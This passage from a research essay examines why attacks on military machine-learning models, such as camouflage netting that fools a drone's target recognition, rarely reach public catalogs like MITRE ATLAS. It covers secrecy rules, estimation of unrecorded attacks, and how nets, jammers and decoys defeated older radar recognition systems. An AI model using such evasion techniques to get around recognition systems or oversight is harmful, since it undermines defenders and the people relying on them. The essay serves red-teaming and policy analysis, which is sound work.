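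The order also protects basic research from classification if it isn't clearly related to national security. A university group could publish a method for printing deceptive netting, and NIST could cite the paper. A technique can therefore appear in the public catalogs while its use in war stays secret.

### Ten years or more

The official who classifies a report must set a date or event for its release. If no earlier date is possible, the standard term is 10 years, which the official can extend to 25. A netting report from 2026 would normally be released in 2036 or, at the latest, 2051. ATLAS launched in October 2020, so no report classified since then for 10 years has reached its release date. By comparison, events since the launch have taken at most about three years to enter ATLAS.

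Records of permanent historical value become public automatically after 25 years, but an agency head can exempt information if its release would weaken state-of-the-art technology in an American weapon or reveal current vulnerabilities. Exempt records generally open after 50 years, though some can stay closed for 75 or longer. The exemptions may not matter much here, since an image classifier from 2026 is unlikely to be state of the art in 2051. It is more likely that the report won't survive, because agencies can destroy records that have no permanent historical value, and a unit's report about a few trucks might well have none.

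Outsiders can also ask for a *mandatory declassification review*. The agency has a year to make its first decision. If it refuses, the requester can appeal within the agency and then to a panel of senior officials. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* describes this panel as having the final word. If the agency misses its deadline, the requester can go straight to the panel, but the panel may send the case back and give the agency another year, so a requester can wait more than two years for a first decision.

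When the panel does release information, it posts it publicly, and other agencies must follow the decision as a precedent. But a request has to describe the document well enough for the agency to find it, so someone who has never heard of the netting can't ask for the report. An agency can also refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists if its existence is itself classified.

### Unclassified but still restricted

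Some material about the netting, such as the contractor's test results after retraining the model, might not be worth classifying. It would probably still be *controlled unclassified information* (CUI), which is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires people to protect. CUI includes technical information with a military use. The contractor would have to keep the results on protected systems and couldn't post them publicly. CUI has no standard expiry date, so this weaker protection can last longer than classification.

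Export control adds another barrier. Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, giving a foreigner technical data about a military item counts as an export, even within the United States. Exports usually need a State Department license or a specific exemption. Foreigners can read ATLAS, so a contractor would need approval before submitting details of how the drone failed. The rules don't cover general scientific principles or already published information, which again favors the university group. Defense contracts also commonly bar companies from releasing even unclassified information about a program without permission.

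### What contractors have to report

Contractors must report some attacks to the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since 2025), but not to the public. This duty comes from the department's contract clause *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024). A company must report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it, according to the consultancy Baker Tilly, and must also hand over any malware it has isolated. The Pentagon rewrote many of its contract rules in 2026 but left this clause unchanged, according to *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’* on the legal news site JD Supra.

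The duty applies to some attacks on machine learning. The information that contractors must protect includes data sets and source code, so if the enemy had broken into the contractor's network and stolen the drone's training images or its model, the contractor would have to report it. But the clause defines a cyber incident as something done through computer networks. The enemy in the invented case used printed netting and no computer, so the contractor has no duty under this clause to report that its model was fooled.

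The rules also have other gaps. According to the Federal Register (2016), the government's official gazette, they cover contractors' *unclassified* systems, and the clause isn't used in contracts that only buy commercial off-the-shelf products. An army that buys ordinary commercial drones may therefore get no reports from the maker.

The Federal Register's 2026 notice *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information, Cyber Incident Reporting, and Cloud Computing* estimates that the Department receives 16,223 responses a year from 1,971 organizations. That figure covers all filings under the reporting rules, so it is not a count of attacks. An average response takes an estimated 25 minutes or so, which suggests that many are routine. Nobody outside the Department can tell how many, if any, concern a machine-learning model.

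If somebody tried to piece the netting incident together, this is roughly what they would find:

| Account of the netting | Main restriction | How it could become public |
|---|---|---|
| The unit's report | Classification, through the drone's guide | Declassification, normally after 10 to 25 years |
| The contractor's test results | CUI, export control and the contract | Government approval |
| An ally's report on the same netting | The ally's own secrecy rules | The ally's consent |
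| A bystander's photo of the trucks | None | Already public |
| A university paper on similar netting | Usually none | Already public |

Only the last two could reach MITRE or NIST without somebody's permission, and neither reveals that an attack worked.

### Reporting laws that leave out defense

New laws on AI incidents won't necessarily bring military cases into public records. The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as deaths or major disruption of critical infrastructure, to national authorities. But Article 2(3) excludes AI systems to the extent that they are sold or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, even if the user is a private company. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, similarly excludes products developed only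 for defense.

EU lawmakers excluded military AI from the AI Act because national security is the responsibility of the member states and because they considered international law a better framework for the use of force. A vehicle-recognition product sold to both police forces and armies still has to comply with the Act because of its civilian use. But if the netting had fooled a French or German military drone, the Act would not have required anyone to report it.

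A US executive order from June 2026 also leaves out the netting. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) says the order sets up a clearinghouse to find software vulnerabilities, confirm them and distribute patches. The Treasury runs it in consultation with the Department of War, the National Security Agency (NSA) and others. The clearinghouse handles software flaws, though, and the usual kind of patch will not stop a model from misreading netting.

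### Sharing among allies

Allies might gain the most from the report, especially if they have bought the same drone. They can receive it under agreements on sharing secrets, but those agreements don't make it public. If a Dutch unit saw the same netting and told the Americans, the Americans would have to protect that information at least as strictly as the Dutch required. The White House order also presumes that leaking a foreign government's information damages national security. Publishing a shared report therefore requires the consent of every country that contributed to it.

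Such exchanges can take place in the NATO research task group that grew out of an exploratory team MITRE began in March 2023. NATO research groups can publish their reports or restrict them to member states, so the group's work may reach red teams in allied countries without appearing in ATLAS. MITRE's leaflet announcing the exploratory team gives only one example of a real attack, the fraud on the Shanghai tax office.

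### Is the secrecy worth it?

The best reason for keeping the netting's effect secret is that the enemy may not know it works. If a truck gets through, the drone may have missed it because of the netting, because of cloud, or because it was pointed elsewhere. Facebook denies spammers the same kind of feedback by delaying its spam verdicts. The enemy, and every other army that might face the same drone, would learn from a public case study that the netting works. The drone's model would remain exposed until a retrained version had been tested and put into use, which takes time.

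This argument weakens as the enemy gets better information of its own. An army that sees its netted trucks survive week after week while its bare ones don't has little need for an ATLAS entry on why. It could also capture a drone and test the netting directly.

The harm from secrecy doesn't shrink in the same way. A team testing another drone, or a supplier whose product is built on the same underlying model, may never learn that this kind of netting defeats this kind of model. Even people with clearances can miss it, because secret information often goes only to those who need it for a particular job. Deputy Secretary of War Steve Feinberg complained of this in a memo of October 5, 2026, writing that outdated classification procedures slow innovation "by trapping vital data in stovepipes". The Air Force had already acknowledged high error rates and frequent overclassification, according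 to ExecutiveGov's article *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. Feinberg wants a pilot program to use AI tools for classifying and declassifying documents. That could correct wrong markings, but a report that officials have rightly marked Secret would remain classified.

Secrecy also weakens oversight. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, Lauren Harper argues that overclassification deprives the public and lawmakers of information about whether government actions are lawful, effective or a good use of money. An army that has paid for a recognition model that some netting can defeat has an interest in avoiding that scrutiny, whatever the rules on classifying information to prevent embarrassment.

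It seems reasonable to keep the drone's name, the exact pattern and the failure rate secret until a better model is in use. Withholding the general lesson from other testers for ten years is harder to justify. The Army could publish a record with a disguised target, as MITRE already allows, or at least circulate a classified version to everyone who tests target recognition.

### How military facts do come out

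Some military weaknesses become public, usually with the details removed. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reports to Congress every year on how weapons performed in tests and publishes an unclassified edition. In recent years the office has also produced a controlled edition with more detail. The unclassified edition might reveal that a drone's recognition software performed poorly against camouflage, but it probably wouldn't include the camouflage pattern.

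Auditors face the same limits. In October 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, reported that military testers had routinely found serious cyber vulnerabilities in weapons under development. One team had guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. The auditors left out the weapons' names and particular flaws so that they could publish the report. Their examples concern ordinary hacking rather than machine learning, but they show that an agency can describe a type of failure without identifying the system.

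Wartime warnings, such as Ukraine's about the LAMEHUG malware, are quicker, but few people outside the armed forces would need one about netting.

Officials can also choose to release secrets. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that the President makes the final decision in some declassification procedures and Congress in others. These decisions can be unpredictable. *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes a former official who worried that letting one man declassify freely could expose cyber exploits and put lives at risk. Such releases would be a poor basis for MITRE's catalog because they would probably cover whatever was politically useful at the time.

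Congress can also ask contractors directly, though this became harder in November 2026. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Places Federal Contractors Between Congress And The Executive Branch* (2026) describes an order that requires contractors to tell the White House when Congress requests information about their government work. They must also follow instructions to withhold communications that the executive branch considers privileged. According to the National Law Review's *A Highwire Act*, much about the order is still unclear, and lawsuits are possible. If the order stands, a committee that asked the drone's maker about the netting would probably wait longer for a less complete answer.

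### Restricted channels the public knows about

Several restricted channels are publicly known, although the information shared through them is not. In June 2026 President Trump re-established the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security requirements for government systems that handle classified information. *Trump signs new order establishing cyberscruity principles for US national security systems* (Hernandez, 2026) reports that the head of the NSA leads the committee and that its tasks include promoting information sharing among agencies. The NSA announced its own AI Security Center in 2023. The Pentagon and its contractors also exchange warnings through a voluntary cybersecurity program, and MITRE has its protected database.

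Any of these could hold a report like the one about the netting, but their public descriptions don't mention a catalog of attacks on military models. The classified testing process that Lennett describes measures how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, not how easily an enemy can fool them. A classified counterpart to ATLAS may exist, but it would be a mistake to assume so.

These rules would keep the netting report out of ATLAS for years, but missing public records don't prove that classified incidents exist, because the public file would look the same whether the armed forces had dozens of such reports or none.

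## What can be inferred about attacks nobody recorded

To become an Incident in ATLAS, an attack has to get through four stages. Somebody notices that something went wrong, works out that it was an attack on the model, and makes it public, and then MITRE accepts the case. The chance of getting through all four is the attack's *inclusion probability*, written π:

*π = P(detected) × P(recognized, if detected) × P(disclosed, if recognized) × P(accepted, if disclosed)*

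Each factor applies only to attacks that got through the stage before, so the formula holds even if the stages affect one another.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe a similar funnel for public databases of AI incidents. Theirs has six stages, partly because they also ask whether a record of the harm survives and whether it fits the database's definitions. They note that biases at different stages multiply. If one attack is half as likely as another to pass each of four stages, it is one sixteenth as likely to reach the catalog.

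### An invented example

Suppose there have been 100 attacks on civilian models and 100 on military ones. All the inputs in this table are invented:

| | Civilian | Military |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of detection | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Chance of recognition, if detected | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of disclosure, if recognized | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Chance of acceptance, if disclosed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
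| Inclusion probability | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Expected entries | 5 | 0.1 |
| Chance of no entry at all | 0.7% | 90% |

The expected number of entries is the number of attacks times π. The catalog should therefore have about 50 civilian entries for every military one, even though the two kinds of attack are equally common. Most of that gap comes from disclosure, which is 20 times less likely for the military attacks.

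The last row uses a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. If attacks reach the catalog independently, the chance of no entry is *e*^(−λ), where λ is the expected number of entries. For the military attacks, λ is 0.1, so the chance of no entry is about 0.90.

A catalog would therefore usually have no military entries even if there had been 100 military attacks, and it would certainly have none if there had been no attacks. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should lower the chance of 100 attacks only from 50% to about 47.5%. If civilian entries were missing instead, the same person should put the chance of 100 civilian attacks below 1%. With these numbers, it would take about 3,000 military attacks to reduce the chance of a catalog with no military entries to 5%.

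Even that probably makes the lack of entries look too informative, because military attacks don't become public independently of one another. One classification guide can keep every attack on a particular drone secret. In the extreme case, either all 100 attacks enter the catalog or none do. If the probability of inclusion is 0.001, there is then a 99.9% chance that the catalog contains none of them.

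Nobody knows the real probability that a given incident will be included. Mengesha and colleagues sort incidents into high, moderate and low chances of inclusion, and put terrorism-related incidents that governments suppress for national security in the moderate group. A camouflaged truck that a drone failed to recognize probably has a lower chance than those, because it may have no witnesses, while a terrorist attack often happens in public view.

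### Weighting the recorded cases

If the inclusion probabilities were known, there would be a simple way to correct the count. Each recorded case would stand for itself and for the similar cases that are missing, so it would count as 1/π cases:

*Estimated total = sum of 1/πᵢ over all recorded cases*

In the example, five civilian entries count as 20 attacks each, for a correct total of 100. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) presents a version that divides the number of recorded cases by their overall chance of inclusion. Both methods increase the count more when the chance of inclusion is smaller.

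The correction fails for the military attacks because it would count each entry as 1,000 attacks. Its estimates would average 100 over many imaginary catalogs, but no single catalog could give that figure. About nine in ten would have no entries for these attacks and give an estimate of zero, and the rest would give 1,000 or more.

If π, the probability that an attack enters the catalog, is exactly zero, the estimate is wrong even on average. No such attack ever appears in the catalog to be weighted, so the estimate is zero however many attacks there were. Attacks that officials have kept classified for at least ten years are close to this case, because ATLAS is only six years old.

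A more basic problem is that knowing π requires knowing how many attacks the catalog missed, which is what the correction is supposed to determine.

### Comparing two lists

The second method doesn't require anyone to know π in advance. It uses two lists of the same kind of event and counts how many events are on both:

*Estimated total = (events on list A × events on list B) ÷ events on both lists*

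Suppose list A has 40 attacks, list B has 50, and 20 are on both. List A contains 20 of the 50 attacks on list B, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of all attacks, the total is 100. Together the lists have 70 different attacks, so 30 are on neither.

Ecologists use this method to count animals, and statisticians have applied more elaborate versions to deaths in war. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) applies one to deaths in Gaza.

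*Multiple Systems Estimation*, from the human rights research group HRDAG, sets strict conditions for the method: the set of events must be fixed, records must be matched perfectly between lists, and every event must have the same chance of appearing on a given list. In its work on undocumented killings, HRDAG (2015) adds that an event's presence on one list shouldn't affect its chance of being on the other. These last two conditions can fail together. If well-publicized attacks are more likely to be on both lists, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.

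ATLAS and the AI Incident Database don't meet these conditions. Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the database, and four of the 68 ATLAS case studies link to it, so the formula gives about 25,000 attacks. That estimate is meaningless because the database includes accidents, three quarters of the ATLAS records are tests, and a link isn't a systematic match between the collections. Both collections also depend on what people have made public.

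The method can't account for attacks that have no chance of appearing on either list, even when its other assumptions hold. Suppose each of two public lists contains half of 100 civilian attacks, independently of the other, and none of 100 military attacks. The lists have 50 events each and 25 in common, so the estimate is 100. The true total is 200, and the error can't be detected from the lists. Applying the formula to the military attacks alone would give zero times zero divided by zero, which is undefined. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) therefore requires a positive chance of finding events on the first list only, on the second only, and on both.

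Adding more lists doesn't remove the difficulty. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) explains that every such estimate rests on an assumption about how the unseen cases relate to the seen ones. That assumption can't be tested with the data, and two models can fit the lists equally well yet give very different totals. The paper advises against producing any estimate when no suitable assumption is available. None is available for public lists of attacks on AI, because nothing known about attacks on chatbots indicates how many attacks on target recognition are missing.

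### A range instead of a number

A more modest approach is to calculate the lowest and highest shares that the missing cases would allow. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) refers to such bounds, named after the economist Charles Manski, which widen as the share of unreported incidents grows. In the invented example, about 195 of the 200 attacks are missing from the catalog. If none of those were military, the military share of all attacks would be 0%, and if all were, it would be 97.5%. The true share, 50%, falls within this range, but so do almost all other possible shares.

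Mengesha and colleagues recommend "principled abstention" when experts' plausible range covers more than a factor of 100. By that rule, people with only public sources shouldn't estimate how many military attacks went unrecorded. Someone with access to secret files might do better, though two armies' lists would be hard to compare if the armies had shared reports.

They also argue that trends can be more reliable than totals, because a bias that stays the same affects every year equally. This doesn't apply to ATLAS, where the bias has changed as academic work gave way to tests of chatbots and agents. The lack of new cases about fooled image classifiers in 2026 is therefore not evidence that such attacks are becoming rarer.

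### Exercises are not a sample of attacks

All of these methods estimate the size of a larger set of events. That set is real attacks for Incidents and tests that researchers ran for Exercises. Even a perfect correction applied to the 50 Exercises in ATLAS would therefore give only the total number of tests, published and unpublished, and would not show how often real attacks happen.

That leaves the 18 Incidents. Even these are hard to count, because one record can cover many events, as the phishing case does. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, covering two cases, and twelve for 2025, covering between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, mainly because some of the 2025 entries described whole groups of users.

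*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which describes a collection of failures and attacks involving AI agents, has a similar problem because a whole malware campaign is entered as one record. It also warns that its counts reflect who publishes reports. One independent research site supplied the largest share of its sources, and companies seldom report attacks that their defenses stopped.

### What MITRE teaches about bias

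MITRE has warned its users about much of this, though in training for ATT&CK rather than ATLAS. The slides are in Pennington (2024), in *Introducing MITRE ATT&CK for Cyber Threat Intelligence Training*. They divide the biases into those that analysts bring with them and those already present in the reports. The table sets the slides' points beside similar patterns in ATLAS:

| Bias in the ATT&CK training | What it means | A similar pattern in ATLAS |
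|---|---|---|
| Source | 92% of the reports behind ATT&CK's examples of attacker groups' techniques came from security vendors, 5% from the press and 3% from governments | Security companies ran 27 of the 50 Exercises |
| Visibility | The data cover what sensors pick up, not all activity | A fooled classifier may leave only a wrong prediction |
| Availability | Vendors report what they see regularly, and analysts remember the techniques they know | Much of the catalog concerns chatbots and agents, which outsiders can test |
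| Victim | Reports depend on how much interest a victim attracts and how open it is about the attack | No armed force has a case study |
| Novelty | Marketing favors new and dramatic attacks, and analysts find them more exciting | Four records on OpenClaw in ten days |

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that incident databases relying on media coverage have too many cases about large, English-speaking AI companies.

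*A tale of two cybers* measured how strong such biases can be in reports on hacking, using 629 public reports from security companies and 71 from independent research centers, all from 2009 to 2018. Only 82 of the company reports (13%) discussed threats to civil society groups such as charities and activists, and only 22 (4%) made them the main subject. The study attributes this to commercial incentives. Public reports serve as advertising, so companies favor unusual methods, famous attackers and victims who resemble paying customers.

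In one phishing campaign by APT28, the Russian group in the LAMEHUG case, civil society made up 21% of the targets, close to governments' 24%. Yet only 15 of 57 company reports on the group mentioned civil society. The study could find this gap because researchers outside the industry had investigated the same attackers. No comparable public source exists for attacks on military models.

The study also shows that commercial bias doesn't always reduce reporting of military cases. Armed forces are good customers, and one company's report on an APT28 phishing campaign found that 41% of the targets were military. Vendors can see attacks on email accounts and computer networks, whoever owns them. They usually can't see a drone's video, so their interest in military customers does little to produce reports of attacks on target recognition.

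Pennington's slides list four remedies: work with other analysts, calibrate the data, add different sources (including one's own), and "prioritize the known over the unknown". The first three can reduce the bias. The fourth is practical for a company whose likely attackers already appear in many reports, but it could worsen the bias for a team testing a drone, because the known cases are civilian.

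### Which uses survive

A catalog of possible methods can be useful without being a representative sample, because one well-documented attack shows that a method works, however the case reached the catalog. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) takes this approach to the AI Incident Database, which it treats as a biased record. It makes no claims about all incidents and compares similar cases to learn why some led to a response and others didn't.

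This is a strong reply, and it holds for much of what people do with ATLAS. A team can use the catalog to list possible attacks, find steps to imitate, or check whether a defense stops a known attack. MITRE's printed patch against face identification is useful for this even though the catalog has few similar cases. But while good evidence for an entry shows that the method is possible, methods missing from the catalog may be possible too. Pennington's slides make the same point about ATT&CK, stating that not all possible techniques are documented, "nor will they ever be".

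Ranking methods by how likely they are is different, because it depends on frequencies:

*Expected entries for A ÷ expected entries for B = (attacks of type A ÷ attacks of type B) × (π for A ÷ π for B)*

The number of entries is a fair guide to which of two kinds of attack is more common only if both are about equally likely to enter the catalog. That may be roughly true for a bank comparing two kinds of prompt injection against commercial chatbots, provided it compares only Incidents and there are enough of them. It isn't true for a defense team comparing prompt injection with camouflage. If the team divided its testing time in proportion to the entries, it would spend none on attacks that had occurred only in secret.

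The red-teaming advice in MITRE ATLAS is to identify relevant attacker behavior in the catalog, then rank it by likelihood and severity. The catalog is still useful for the first step despite its bias toward recorded attacks. For the ranking, a team can estimate severity by studying its own system, but it needs a source other than the catalog to estimate likelihood.

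## Decoys and camouflage against automatic target recognition before deep learning

A red team that can't get likelihoods from ATLAS can look at what armies have done. Armies have long hidden vehicles from radar and infrared sensors and set out decoys to draw fire. According to the US Army's *FM 20-3 Camouflage, Concealment, and Decoys*, a manual for company-level leaders, these skills are as important as marksmanship. Researchers have also measured how well older recognition software identified vehicles whose appearance had changed, so this record includes error rates, which the ATLAS case studies seldom give.

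### A recognition system from 1997

*Synthetic-aperture radar* (SAR) combines the echoes an aircraft collects along its flight path into one detailed image. It works at night and in most weather. It can also produce more images than people have time to study. In the 1990s, planners expected a single Global Hawk drone to cover 140,000 square kilometers a day, roughly the area of North Korea.

*The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP* (Novak, Owirka and colleagues, 1997) describes a three-stage software system that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory developed to help analysts report on the missile launchers and vehicles in an area. Seven analysts and a supervisor usually took about 30 minutes to produce a report. With the new system, two analysts and a supervisor could do it in five.

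The *detector* looked for objects that stood out from the ground. Detectors of this type compare the brightness *x* of each pixel with the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of the pixels around it, and mark the pixel if

*(x − μ) / σ > K*

where *K* is a threshold, set to 3.5 in this system. The software grouped neighboring bright pixels into objects about the size of a vehicle and cut out a small image of each.

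The *discriminator* then rejected clutter, meaning trees, buildings and other objects that weren't targets. It measured properties such as an object's diameter and how much of it was bright, and compared them with the same measurements from known vehicles. *Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System* (Novak et al., 1993) describes an earlier Lincoln Laboratory system in which this stage used texture to reject natural clutter and left man-made objects to the final stage.

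The *classifier* compared each remaining image with stored templates. A template was an average picture of one type of vehicle seen from one direction. The team made 72 for each of ten types, one for every 5° of heading. The software calculated the mean squared error between the image and each template:

*MSE = (1/N) · Σ (xᵢ − tᵢ)²*

Here *xᵢ* and *tᵢ* are the brightness of the same pixel in the image and the template, and *N* is the number of pixels. The template with the smallest error gave the vehicle's type, but the software could also return "unknown". Analysts then compared the image with the best-matching templates, so an enemy had to fool the analysts as well as the software.

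Novak and colleagues tested the whole chain on 1,528 vehicle images and 30 square kilometers of ground without targets, at a resolution of one meter:

| After this stage | Vehicles still detected | False alarms per square kilometer |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | 95% | 30 |
| Discriminator | 90% | About 1 |
| Classifier | 80% | About 0.1 |

Each stage removed most of the remaining false alarms but also discarded some real vehicles. Classifying the vehicles was harder than detecting them, and the classifier was correct on only 70% of its test images.

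Other systems used different hand-made features. *Discriminative models for robust image classification* (2016) lists edges, corners and wavelets (which separate an image's fine detail from its broad shapes) among those that researchers had tried over two decades. Researchers applied recognition software to infrared images as well as radar.

### What deception does to each stage

The detector's formula shows two ways to hide a vehicle. Netting that absorbs or scatters radar waves lowers *x*. Jamming, or parking among trees and buildings, makes the surroundings brighter or more uneven, which raises *μ* or *σ*. If the ground has a mean brightness of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a pixel has to exceed 17 to be marked. If the standard deviation rises to 4, the pixel has to exceed 24, so the detector no longer marks a vehicle with a brightness of 20, even though the vehicle's brightness hasn't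 changed. In an infrared image, a warm engine stands out from cooler ground in much the same way, so a screen or insulation over the engine can hide it.

Changes to a vehicle's outline mainly affect the later stages. Army Study Guide's *Techniques of Employing Camouflage, Cover and Concealment*, compiled from the Army manual, calls this "disrupting". Soldiers can paint patterns on a vehicle, drape nets over parts of it or attach shape disrupters such as camouflage sails. A vehicle disguised this way may still be bright enough to pass the detector but have the wrong dimensions for the discriminator or match no template. The US Army Mobility Research and Development Command's *Decoy and Deception Techniques* compiles designs that the command developed or evaluated from 1970 to 1979, including a disrupter that folds like an umbrella and fits in a carrying bag.

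Unlike camouflage, a decoy has to get through every stage and look right to the analyst if it is to draw a missile. A crude decoy may get only as far as the classifier, but it still uses computing time, and analysts' time too if the software passes it on.

### Tests on the MSTAR vehicles

The best public measurements come from a DARPA program called MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition). In the fall of 1995, an airborne radar from Sandia National Laboratories collected images of military vehicles at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama. The publicly released images became the standard benchmark for recognizing vehicles by radar. In the usual test, researchers train a system on images taken at a *depression angle* (how steeply the radar looks down) of 17° and test it at 15°. Tests under *extended operating conditions* add further differences between the training and test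 images, such as a larger change in angle, a different version of the vehicle, a different turret position or a change in how much of the vehicle is visible.

Novak and colleagues used three Soviet-designed T-72 tanks. They made templates from the first, then tested the classifier on the second, which had fuel drums on the back, and the third, which lacked the first tank's side skirts. They also tested it on a Humvee, which had no template, so the right answer was "unknown".

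| Resolution | All test vehicles | T-72 with fuel drums | T-72 without skirts | Humvee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 93.9% | 85% | 98% | 77% |
| 0.5 m | 84.1% | 85% | 96% | 25% |
| 1.0 m | 45.4% | 37% | 51% | 9% |

At the finest resolution, the software failed to identify the tank with fuel drums in 39 of 255 images, but failed on the tank without skirts in only 4 of 251. It labeled the tank "unknown" in all of these cases. At one-meter resolution, it misidentified the tank with fuel drums as an American vehicle in 101 images and correctly identified it as a T-72 in only 94. Most of this drop in accuracy came from the coarser resolution, though, since the software also did badly on the tank without skirts.

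At half-meter resolution, the software classified the Humvee as an M113, an American armored personnel carrier, in 115 of 244 images, making it an accidental decoy. Nobody had disguised the Humvee or put the fuel drums on the tank to fool a radar, so an enemy who chose such changes deliberately would presumably do better. The side with the radar can improve too. When the team sharpened the highest-resolution images with extra processing, the software recognized the tank with fuel drums 91% of the time.

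Jones and Bhanu (2001), in *Recognizing articulated objects in SAR images*, point out that templates are impractical for a tank with a rotating turret, because 360 turret angles and 360 headings make 129,600 combinations. They compared the 40 brightest points on vehicles with the turret turned and facing forward. Only about 16% of the points were on exactly the same pixel, but 56% were within one pixel.

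Jones and Bhanu built a system around those surviving points. For each pair of bright points in an image, it looked up which vehicles had a pair with similar spacing and brightness, and counted each match as a vote. When the turrets were turned, it correctly identified 190 of 192 images of a T-72 and an anti-aircraft gun and labeled the other two "unknown". It also classified a Soviet scout car, which it had no model of, as a T-72 in 32 of 254 images. The test was fairly easy because it involved only two target types and used the same two vehicles they had built their models from.

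A large change in viewing angle also makes recognition harder, because the same vehicle can look different in a radar image taken from a steeper angle. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) describes a common test of this that uses images at depression angles of 15°, 30° and 45°. Only three types of vehicle have test images at 45° in the standard set, so random guesses among them would be right a third of the time.

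None of the five most common MSTAR tests under "extended operating conditions" uses a net or a decoy, so they reveal less about camouflage than their name suggests. The tests, listed by Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, change the angle, target version, noise, visibility or resolution. Researchers add the noise to the images afterward, at up to ten times the strength of the signal, and in the common visibility test they artificially hide 10% to 50% of the target. Random noise is a weak substitute for an enemy jammer, whose operator can choose what to transmit.

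The data set is also seriously flawed because the image backgrounds are so strongly related to the targets that software can score well even after the target has been removed. High accuracy may therefore come partly from recognizing the ground. If so, a camouflage net could have little effect in a test and a large one in the field, where the ground is different. Researchers also know the test images in advance, and they use more than 33 versions of the extended tests, so results from different papers are hard to compare.

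Trials with real nets and decoys would be better evidence. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, says the US armed forces have a joint Center for Countermeasures that tests ways of defeating American and foreign weapons and sensors, and that its work includes equipment for testing infrared countermeasures that protect aircraft. These descriptions confirm that trials take place, but a red team would also need to know how often a given net defeated a given algorithm, and those results are much harder to find than MSTAR scores.

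### The dispute over Kosovo

Field evidence comes from NATO's air war against Yugoslavia in 1999. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that many of the tanks NATO had supposedly damaged were wooden decoys draped with plastic sheeting. Evans's article in the London *Times*, *Nato dropped thousands of bombs on dummy roads, bridges and soldiers* (1999), describes a wider range of fakes. In an NDU Press article (2019), a NATO pilot recalls that decoys became more common as the war went on.

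How much they achieved is disputed. *Why Did Slobo Cave? (IV)* (1999), a commentary from that July, gives the Pentagon's count and a much lower one from the magazine *U.S. News*. Newsweek's *Kosovo Cover-Up*, published in May 2000, adds the Serb commander's figure. The Irish Times' *Report claims NATO lost war in Kosovo* repeats the results that Newsweek had obtained from a survey on the ground. They counted different things:

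| Who counted | When | Tanks | What the number means | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO officials | End of the war | 150 | Disabled | Los Angeles Times |
| Pentagon | June 10, 1999 | 122 | Destroyed | *Why Did Slobo Cave? (IV)* |
| General Pavkovic, the Serb ground commander | End of the war | 13 | Lost | Newsweek |
| The London *Times* | June 24, 1999 | 13 | Damaged | Evans |
| General Clark, NATO's commander in Europe | By July 10, 1999 | 110 | Disabled | Los Angeles Times |
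| NATO sources | July 1999 | Fewer than 20 | Destroyed | *Why Did Slobo Cave? (IV)* |
| NATO's survey team, in a draft | Published May 2000 | 14 | Verifiably destroyed | The Irish Times |

The highest figure is more than ten times the lowest. Clark dismissed Pavkovic's count as "Serb disinformation" but sent about 30 experts to Kosovo to check. Newsweek reported that the team could verify the destruction of 18 armored personnel carriers, not 220, and 20 artillery pieces, not 450. *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed* (Dejevsky, 2000) reports that the team logged 58 accurate strikes, compared with the 744 that NATO had "confirmed".

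The Air Force side rejected this reading. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks*, the reporters had a working draft from one part of the survey, and General John Corley, who led the analysis, knew of no suppressed report. *True Blue* (2000), in the same magazine, calls the study honest and impressively detailed. According to The Independent, Corley told reporters that wrecks were missing because armies routinely clear the battlefield and the Serbs had taken damaged vehicles away for repair or spare parts. Counting wrecks can't settle the dispute, because there is no wreck to count whether a tank was towed away or never existed.

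It's even harder to tell how many of the errors were due to decoys. In NATO's later assessment, nine of the reported hits were on decoys and 60 were impossible to confirm. According to a letter to Air & Space Forces Magazine defending Newsweek, pilots claimed 181 tank hits. If both sources refer to the same claims, decoys account for about 5% of them, which is hard to reconcile with the "many" in the Los Angeles Times, although the 60 unconfirmed hits could include more decoys.

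Some errors did not involve decoys. The letter quotes the survey team as finding it reasonable to assume that pilots had misidentified some of the destroyed military vehicles, and even many civilian ones. It also says that only 40 of the 956 weapons NATO used against tanks were precision-guided, so a low count of destroyed tanks may reflect bombs that missed as well as successful deception.

Even a reliable count of decoys would not give a failure rate for software. The accounts describe pilots, often at high altitude, who believed they had hit tanks, and analysts who later accepted some of those claims. No account attributes the errors to a recognition algorithm. Kosovo is good evidence that a weaker army will build decoys out of cheap materials and that trained people with modern sensors will sometimes attack them. The numbers don't show whether a drone with target recognition would do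 better or worse than those pilots.

### From templates to learned models

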